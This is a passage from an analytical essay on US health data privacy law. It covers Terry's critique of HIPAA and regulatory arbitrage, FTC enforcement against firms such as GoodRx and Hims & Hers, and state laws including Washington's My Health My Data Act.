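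Terry acknowledges that his remedy has limits. Most of the research that the public takes part in through consumer devices will never go before a review board. Doctors who recommend an app may face legal trouble if it is unsafe or mishandles data, and he told the subcommittee that no "sane physician" would recommend one without knowing it thoroughly. A company's internal ethics board can make its promises more credible, but makes them less credible if it fails.

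A bigger limit is that app stores have power only over apps, and a supermarket can send loyalty-card data to a broker without using an app. Intermediaries therefore help least with the problem Terry puts first.

### Are health data different?

Keeping special rules for medical records assumes some version of health privacy exceptionalism. Riley (2018), in *Big Data, HIPAA, and the Common Rule*, asks whether data from health care really differ from other personal data. Much useful information, including information about patients' behaviour and preferences, is outside the medical record, and Riley thinks it may be more actionable than the record. She considers HIPAA out of date and "way too complicated", and wants a comprehensive approach that does not divide data by industry.

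Terry agrees with much of this, since his upstream law would also apply across industries, but he still defends exceptionalism. He told Congress that Americans have a deep-rooted cultural expectation of health privacy, and in the 2014 article he added an argument from autonomy, quoting the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: "The right to authorize access is basic."

I am not sure that argument justifies a special privacy law for health. A right to decide who may observe you covers bank statements and love letters as much as blood tests, so it better supports a general privacy law.

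A stronger reply starts from the relationship between doctor and patient instead of the data. Terry does not make it in the 2014 conclusion, but it fits his account of where medical confidentiality came from. Patients have to tell doctors embarrassing or dangerous things to get treated, and they can't switch to a doctor who doesn't need to know. It makes sense to hold doctors to a special duty of confidence even if a data broker could infer the same facts from a patient's purchases. HIPAA would then protect the medical relationship, and a general law would protect personal data everywhere else, so Congress would not need to define "health data" for either.

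The point-of-use rules would still need to define health, but forbidding an insurer to act on a predicted illness is easier than listing every kind of data that might predict one.

### Care and research

Data liquidity is the ease with which health data move between those who want to use them for care or research. Riley argues that HIPAA hampers the use of health-care data, especially when combined with data from other sources, and that current regulations put inconsistent and sometimes onerous duties on researchers. Price and Cohen (2019), in *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data*, also recognise that reducing privacy risks has drawbacks for patients and the health system. A purpose limitation could add to those drawbacks, because big-data research often uses data for purposes other than the original one.

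Terry and Francis (2006) wanted patients to have full control over their electronic records by default, with very few exceptions, even if this made the records less complete and harder to exchange. In the 2014 article, Terry granted that more data liquidity may be good for health care, but thought it less likely to be good for privacy. He objected to a proposal from the consulting firm McKinsey to make data sharing the default.

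In his 2016 testimony, Terry put less weight on the conflict. He told the subcommittee that "regulation versus innovation" was a poor framing because health apps faced too much regulation in some respects and too little in others. He also argued that doctors and consumers would not fully embrace the most disruptive apps until federal law protected health information everywhere. This argument also applies to liquidity, since people who trust the rules have less reason to withhold information. Geoghegan and colleagues make a related argument about patients who delay care because they expect companies to track them.

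This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but people have taken up health apps in enormous numbers without any such law. At the same hearing, Representative Susan Brooks cited a forecast that 500 million smartphone users would have one within a year. Terry also did not claim that good rules would remove every conflict. He agreed that doctors could make better sense of a blood-pressure reading if they also knew about the patient's environment, but warned that processing so much data might require moving it from encrypted phones to the cloud, where the privacy and security risks are greater.

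Work on "shadow health records", the health information companies assemble about people outside their official records, suggests a way to separate useful research from data brokering. The University of Michigan's *More light needed on medical “shadow records” and “black box” tools* quotes Kayte Spector-Bagdady, one of the researchers, as saying that industry can help innovation but that using loopholes to collect health data without people's knowledge is "predatory". She and her colleagues wanted clearer regulations to allow research in the public interest. An upstream law could exempt supervised research while still stopping the sale of the diabetes inference.

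Obstacles other than privacy law also keep health data from being shared. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is meant to stop "information blocking", in which holders of electronic records obstruct sharing. Konnoth, in *Regulatory De-Arbitrage in Twenty-First Century Cures Act's Health Information Regulation*, explains that most of its penalties apply only to participants in a voluntary certification programme, and that joining the national health-data network is voluntary too. Firms that don't want to share can stay out of both. Konnoth expects the government's incentives to work for certification but finds them weaker for the network.

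So regulatory arbitrage can reduce data liquidity as well as privacy. It seems to follow, though neither Terry nor Konnoth says so in these works, that Congress could increase data sharing by strengthening the duty to share, without relaxing the rules on brokers. Research could still become less reliable if researchers had to ask every patient for consent, as Terry's 2012 essay might suggest, because patients who refused could differ from those who agreed.

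### General and sectoral laws

Nissenbaum and colleagues share Terry's view that companies evade sectoral privacy laws, but doubt that a general law alone would solve the problem. In one of the two kinds of evasion they describe, the "scoping dodge", a company does much the same thing as a regulated business but falls outside the legal definition. Fertility apps, for example, record users' cycles, temperatures and pregnancy tests, and arguably count as health-care providers under HIPAA, but they escape the law because they generally don't send the electronic billing transactions that would make them covered entities.

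In an "exception dodge", the law covers the company, but an exception frees the data from the law's restrictions. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law from 1999, covers Google Pay because it applies to financial activities and not just to banks. But it lets companies under common ownership share data freely, so Google Pay can pass payment information to the rest of Alphabet, including its advertising business, despite the law's wide reach. HIPAA's treatment of de-identified records looks like a similar problem, although Nissenbaum and colleagues do not use it as an example.

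They also think general laws tend to be weak, because every industry lobbies to dilute them, and clumsy, because they treat different settings alike. Requiring explicit consent for every use of health data would interfere with ordinary treatment, for which HIPAA does not require consent. Neither California nor the European Union applies one rule to everything. California exempts HIPAA's covered entities from its general law, and European law has separate provisions for health care. California's law also applies only to businesses above a certain size, so it does not cover smaller companies, however intrusive they are.

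Terry is less happy with California's exemption, and complained in 2020 that it perpetuates fragmentation. That complaint is hard to reconcile with a hybrid that keeps HIPAA for health care. His best answer is probably that separate rules do little harm if the special ones are at least as strict as the general ones. HIPAA does not meet that condition for data collection. If the hybrid's new limits did not apply to hospitals, a hospital could be freer to collect data than a supermarket.

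Nissenbaum and colleagues would instead have Congress set one general standard, which agencies would turn into detailed rules for particular sectors and judges would apply everywhere else. The test would be whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. A court would consider whom the data describe, who sends and receives them, what kind of data they are, and the conditions under which they are shared. A shopper expects the supermarket to record the sale of a testing kit but is unlikely to expect a life insurer to receive a predicted diagnosis, so the broker would probably lose.

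They acknowledge that the drawback is uncertainty. Terry counts uncertainty as part of regulatory disruption, and he argues that it keeps responsible businesses away while weak rules attract less scrupulous ones. Detailed sector rules would help in common situations, but Terry sees most of the disruption in new products, where companies would have to wait for a judge to rule. A flat ban on selling inferred diagnoses to insurers would be much easier to understand, but also easier for a broker to get around, perhaps by selling a "lifestyle score" that never mentions diabetes.

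## How the FTC and state laws reach health data outside HIPAA

In the 2016 chapter on big data and regulatory arbitrage, Terry concluded that the FTC's powers "remain the primary defenses against big data abuses". In 2020 Terry called those powers thin and compared the FTC with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which mostly acts after a product has proved dangerous. Both judgements can be right, since the FTC's powers may be weak but still the best available. Since then the FTC has brought a series of cases against health companies, and several states have passed laws for health data that HIPAA does not cover.

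### Deception and unfairness

The FTC's general power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts ...".

Deception depends on what a company tells its customers. An app maker that promises to keep readings private and then sends them to an advertiser has deceived its users. It is much harder to accuse an app maker of deception if it promises nothing or accurately describes the sharing in its privacy policy. Data brokers are even harder to accuse, because they usually haven't told the people in their files anything.

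The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise about it. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC argued that the Wyndham hotel chain's poor security was unfair after several breaches compromised the accounts of 600,000 customers. Wyndham replied that this was not "unfair" in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the FTC in 2015. Terry considered the FTC's use of unfairness the most far-reaching legal development in privacy and security.

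The FTC made a similar argument against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, over the alleged exposure of patient information. It also argued that its authority did not depend on whether HIPAA covered the laboratory. Terry thought this would make it harder for app developers to exploit gaps between HIPAA and FTC regulation.

LabMD appealed, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order. The judges assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be unfair. They objected that the order demanded a "reasonable" security programme without telling LabMD what it had to do or stop doing. The FTC therefore kept its authority over health data but needed to write more specific orders.

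Section 5 largely resolves Terry's complaint about reach, because it applies to both app makers and laboratories. It does much less to make protection stricter. Deception cases mostly concern what happens to data after collection, and a company can collect a great deal of data without deceiving anyone about it.

### Companies that shared health data with advertisers

GoodRx offers prescription discounts and online medical visits. It had promised users that it would never share their personal or health details with advertisers or other outside companies, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information* (2023). AllOnGeorgia reported that GoodRx also advertised with a seal reading "HIPAA Secure: Patient Data Protected", although it was not a HIPAA-covered entity.

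In August 2019 GoodRx made lists of users who had bought particular medicines and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook, according to the complaint quoted in MediaPost's *GoodRx Fined For Allegedly Sharing Consumer Data With Ad Platforms*. GoodRx labelled the users by medicine and showed them health advertisements. A hospital would have needed each patient's written authorisation to do the same, so the campaign fits Terry's description of arbitrage quite well.

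In February 2023, the FTC alleged that GoodRx had engaged in deception and had also acted unfairly by failing to prevent unauthorised disclosures and by using health information for advertising without consent. WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First of Its Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023) suggested that the FTC might object to any advertising use of health data without express consent, even if the company's privacy policy disclosed it. If so, a company could no longer avoid FTC action simply by making weaker privacy promises.

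GoodRx paid a $1.5 million FTC penalty for violating the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell users about certain disclosures. The rule mattered because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC's order also permanently bars GoodRx from sharing users' health data with outside companies for advertising. The FTC had never before sought such a ban, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023), and GoodRx accepted it without admitting wrongdoing.

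Three months later, the FTC made similar allegations against Easy Healthcare, which makes a fertility app. It said the company had shared users' health information without their express consent, contrary to its own statements, and had not notified them. Easy Healthcare agreed to a $100,000 penalty under the breach rule and a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*.

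Other settlements contain different limits:

- Cerebral, an online therapy company, had to pay more than $7 million, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Health Privacy Enforcement Action Against Telehealth Company Cerebral*. Geoghegan and colleagues note that it must stop using sensitive health data for targeted advertising but may still use them to analyse how well its advertisements work.
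- Monument, an alcohol-treatment service, had to direct the companies that received its users' data to delete them. The FTC also required it to limit how long it keeps health information.
- 1Health.io, a genetic-testing company, paid $75,000. The FTC told it to have its laboratories destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days, and to get express consent before sharing health data.

Most of these terms are downstream. The bans on sharing data for advertising also have a point-of-use element, since they target one purpose, but they do not themselves limit how much data a company collects. Monument's retention limit is a modest form of data minimisation.

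Each order also binds only the company that agreed to it. Geoghegan and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot regulate the whole market case by case, and that it has not made full use of its authority. Settlements leave the unfairness theory untested, because no court has to decide whether advertising with health data is unfair when a company has disclosed it.

The cases so far also involve companies that people chose to use, whereas Terry wanted regulators to start with brokers. The FTC usually has to rely on unfairness when it pursues a broker, as it has with sellers of location data. A 2024 order barred one seller, X-Mode Social, from selling records of visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics. A broker that infers diabetes from grocery purchases would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to prove substantial injury from a sale that the shopper probably never learns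 about.

### A breach rule that covers deliberate sharing

Congress ordered the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2009 because some companies that HIPAA did not cover held consumers' health information. The FTC could enforce the rule from February 2010 but brought no case under it for thirteen years.

In 2021 the FTC interpreted the Health Breach Notification Rule to mean that a health app also commits a breach if it discloses sensitive information without the user's authorisation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces First Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule* explains. Most people had at first taken "breach" to mean hacking or theft. The FTC then wrote its broader reading into the rule. The amendments took effect on 29 July 2024, according to Venable's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*. After a breach of unsecured health information, a company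 has to tell the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media.

The rule is downstream in form, since it requires notice after a breach, but in practice it works partly as a confidentiality rule. An app maker that wants to send readings to an advertiser must either get authorisation first or announce its own breach, and few companies would choose the latter. How much authorisation is enough remains unclear, because the FTC chose not to define the word and called it "a fact-specific inquiry", according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps After the FTC's Revised Breach Notification*.

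The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule excludes HIPAA covered entities, and business associates when they are working for a covered entity, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, checked in February 2026. This exclusion does little harm because HIPAA has its own breach rule. A firm that runs one app for a hospital and sells another to the public has to follow both rules.

The more serious limit is that the rule covers only personal health records and the businesses connected with them. It protects what Terry calls patient-curated data, such as the readings people log in an app, fairly well. It probably doesn't apply to a broker who uses loyalty-card data, because the broker keeps no health record on the shopper's behalf.

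### Enforcement in 2026

According to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026), the FTC wrote to 13 data brokers in February 2026 about a 2024 law that forbids them to transfer Americans' sensitive data, including health data, to foreign adversaries or companies those adversaries control. The law is a rare federal rule aimed directly at brokers. But it restricts who may receive the data, so a broker can still sell a list of probable diabetics to an American life insurer without breaking it.

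On 29 July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, which sells prescription medicines online by subscription. Utah and Los Angeles County's lawyers, acting on behalf of California, joined the suit. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), customers answered 25 to 50 questions about their medical history on a service the company called "100% online, private, and secure". The company allegedly gave customer lists to Meta and Snap, and put tracking code from at least thirteen other advertising businesses on its website.

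The FTC sued Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations and deceptive billing practices, claims the company called "baseless" (Hughes, 2026). In November the FTC (2026) announced that five more states had joined the case: Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin. The FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

The FTC's privacy claims against Hims & Hers are narrower in one respect than those against GoodRx. The FTC alleges that the company made false promises and left out important facts, but it does not bring a separate unfairness claim about privacy or use the breach rule. Its main argument therefore depends on what the company told customers, which is the limitation Terry described in 2020.

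The FTC also makes a claim under a federal law on online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose all "material terms" before they take a customer's billing details. The agency used to focus on terms such as the price, the billing dates and how to cancel, but it now argues that sharing health data with advertisers is a material term too, according to Alston & Bird (2026). If the court agrees, a company selling health subscriptions would have to disclose the sharing even if it had never promised privacy. That would not help people who use free apps or whose data a broker holds, because they have not bought a subscription.

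The states' claims focus more on consumer choice. California alleges that Hims & Hers disclosed health information without consent, and Utah alleges that it gave customers no clear chance to opt out, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks for Digital Health* (2026). The earlier settlements did not test regulators' recent theories. In *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026), Venable expects this case to be an important test of them if it is litigated.

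### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State has gone much further than the FTC. Its legislature passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, partly in response to the *Dobbs* decision, and the act took effect on 31 March 2024, according to the National Law Review. It applies to businesses that operate in Washington or serve consumers there. Small businesses had longer to comply but must follow the same rules. The act protects Washington residents and anyone whose data a business collects in the state, including a woman who travels there for an abortion.

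Washington defines "consumer health data" very broadly. Geoghegan and colleagues list diagnoses, medicines, bodily measurements, genetic data and location data that could show someone seeking care. The definition also covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", such as "proxy" data. Target has used shoppers' purchases to give them a pregnancy score. Such a score is a health-data proxy in Terry's sense, and it counts as health data under Washington's definition.

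A business needs consent to collect health data unless the data are needed to provide what the consumer asked for. Consent must be specific and voluntary, and accepting general terms of use does not count. To sell the data, the business needs a separate signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Consumers can also withdraw consent, see their data and have them deleted.

The act also bans certain "geofences", virtual boundaries that let a company detect phones near a health facility. Companies may not use them to track people seeking care, collect their health data or send them related advertisements. Geoghegan and colleagues describe how a broker sold data on visits to nearly 600 Planned Parenthood locations, and an anti-abortion group used the data to deliver more than 14 million advertisements.

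Washington uses all three kinds of protection. The consent requirement and the ban on collecting data through geofences are upstream, the authorisation required for sales is downstream, and the ban on sending advertisements through geofences is a point-of-use rule. However, Washington has no point-of-use rule to stop a life insurer from charging more because of a predicted illness.

Under the act, a broker that used loyalty-card data to infer that a Washington shopper has diabetes would need her consent to make the inference and her signature to sell it. Few people would give either to a company they had never heard of, so for brokers the consent rule is close to a ban. It is weaker against app makers, who can ask for consent at the moment someone wants to use the app. Geoghegan and colleagues consider this the act's main weakness, because users still have to understand what they are agreeing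 to.

### Lawsuits and costs in Washington

Both the state attorney general and consumers can enforce the act. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees, and a court may triple the damages, according to Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025). Geoghegan and colleagues call consumers' right to sue the act's most critical provision. But consumers sue through Washington's general consumer-protection law, which requires an injury to "business or property". Someone whose diagnosis has reached an advertiser may find it hard to show a financial loss.

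The first lawsuit under the act, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, was filed in February 2025, more than ten months after the act took effect, although some critics had predicted frivolous lawsuits, according to Dailyfly's *Lawsuit Against Amazon Provides First Test of WA's Health Data Privacy Law*. A Washington resident alleges that Amazon collected location data through code it supplied to other companies' apps, including OfferUp and the Weather Channel. Users may have shared their location with an app without realising that Amazon would receive it too. Amazon denies the claims.

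In January 2026, Geoghegan and colleagues reported only that the plaintiff had filed the case, and they mentioned no ruling under the act. The attorney general has published guidance on several of the act's broad terms, but until judges interpret them, companies will have to guess how far "consumer health data" extends, so some regulatory disruption remains.

Nahra thinks the definition is too broad. He works next door to a hospital in Washington, DC, and points out that a law like this would treat his location as health data while he sat at his desk. A drug company looking for clinical-trial volunteers of a certain age and sex might also be making a health "inference" about them. Nahra says the act makes it harder to recruit specific patients for trials. A narrower definition would avoid some of these problems but give brokers more room to sell proxies for health data under another name.

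Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) explains that the act covers health data that HIPAA does not. HIPAA covers a glucose result in a clinic's file, and the Washington act covers the copy in an app. Both copies now have substantial protection. The app maker faces a stricter limit on collection than the clinic does, whereas usually the clinic faces the stricter rules. Patients still have to work out which law applies, and the app's copy may have far less protection if they live in another state.

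### Maryland, California and Vermont

Maryland's general privacy law relies less on consent. It limits the collection of consumer health data to what is "strictly necessary" for the product or service a person requests, and it bans the sale of sensitive data. Geoghegan and colleagues prefer this model to Washington's. It is closer to the upstream protection Terry wants, because a diabetes app could not collect unnecessary data just by getting users to tap "agree".

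California's general privacy law mostly regulates data after companies have collected it. Companies must disclose what they hold, delete it on request and stop selling it if the consumer objects. Amendments approved in 2020 put medical, genetic, biometric and location data in a "sensitive" category with stricter requirements. Terry disliked the law's exemption for HIPAA entities, but he thought the law greatly increased protection for data from consumer health technology. The law helps least against data brokers, because people cannot object to a sale by a company they don't know exists.

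Vermont tried to solve that problem in 2018 by requiring data brokers to register with the state and declare whether people can opt out. More than 120 had registered when Terry wrote in 2020. People can use the registry to find out whom to contact, but registration does not restrict collection, disclosure or use, so it addresses only a small part of his criticism.

California's Delete Act of 2023 makes registration more useful by letting residents send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. The act required brokers to begin processing these requests in August 2026. It gives people the right to delete that Terry recommended and applies it to the companies he most wanted to regulate. The right is still downstream, because a broker can collect data and sell a prediction before the request arrives, and deleting the broker's copy does not remove the buyer's.

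### New York and Congress

Connecticut and Nevada have passed laws similar to Washington's, but they do not allow private lawsuits, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). New York's legislature passed a Health Information Privacy Act that also does not allow private lawsuits, and in February 2025 the bill was waiting for the governor's signature. It had not become law by April 2026, when Nahra wrote that he expected New York to adopt a consumer health privacy law later that year.

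By then twenty states had general privacy laws, which cover much of the health data outside HIPAA. Nahra described a late-2025 federal bill on consumer health data as important but unlikely to pass, and he saw little chance of a general federal privacy law in 2026.

He also thought a general law could complicate the rules, because recent proposals would exempt organisations that HIPAA already covers. Nahra partly blames the health-care industry, whose position he sums up as "leave us alone, we have HIPAA". Such an exemption could still fit Terry's hybrid if the new law put real limits on brokers and app makers, but it would not close the gap in the rules on hospitals' own data collection.
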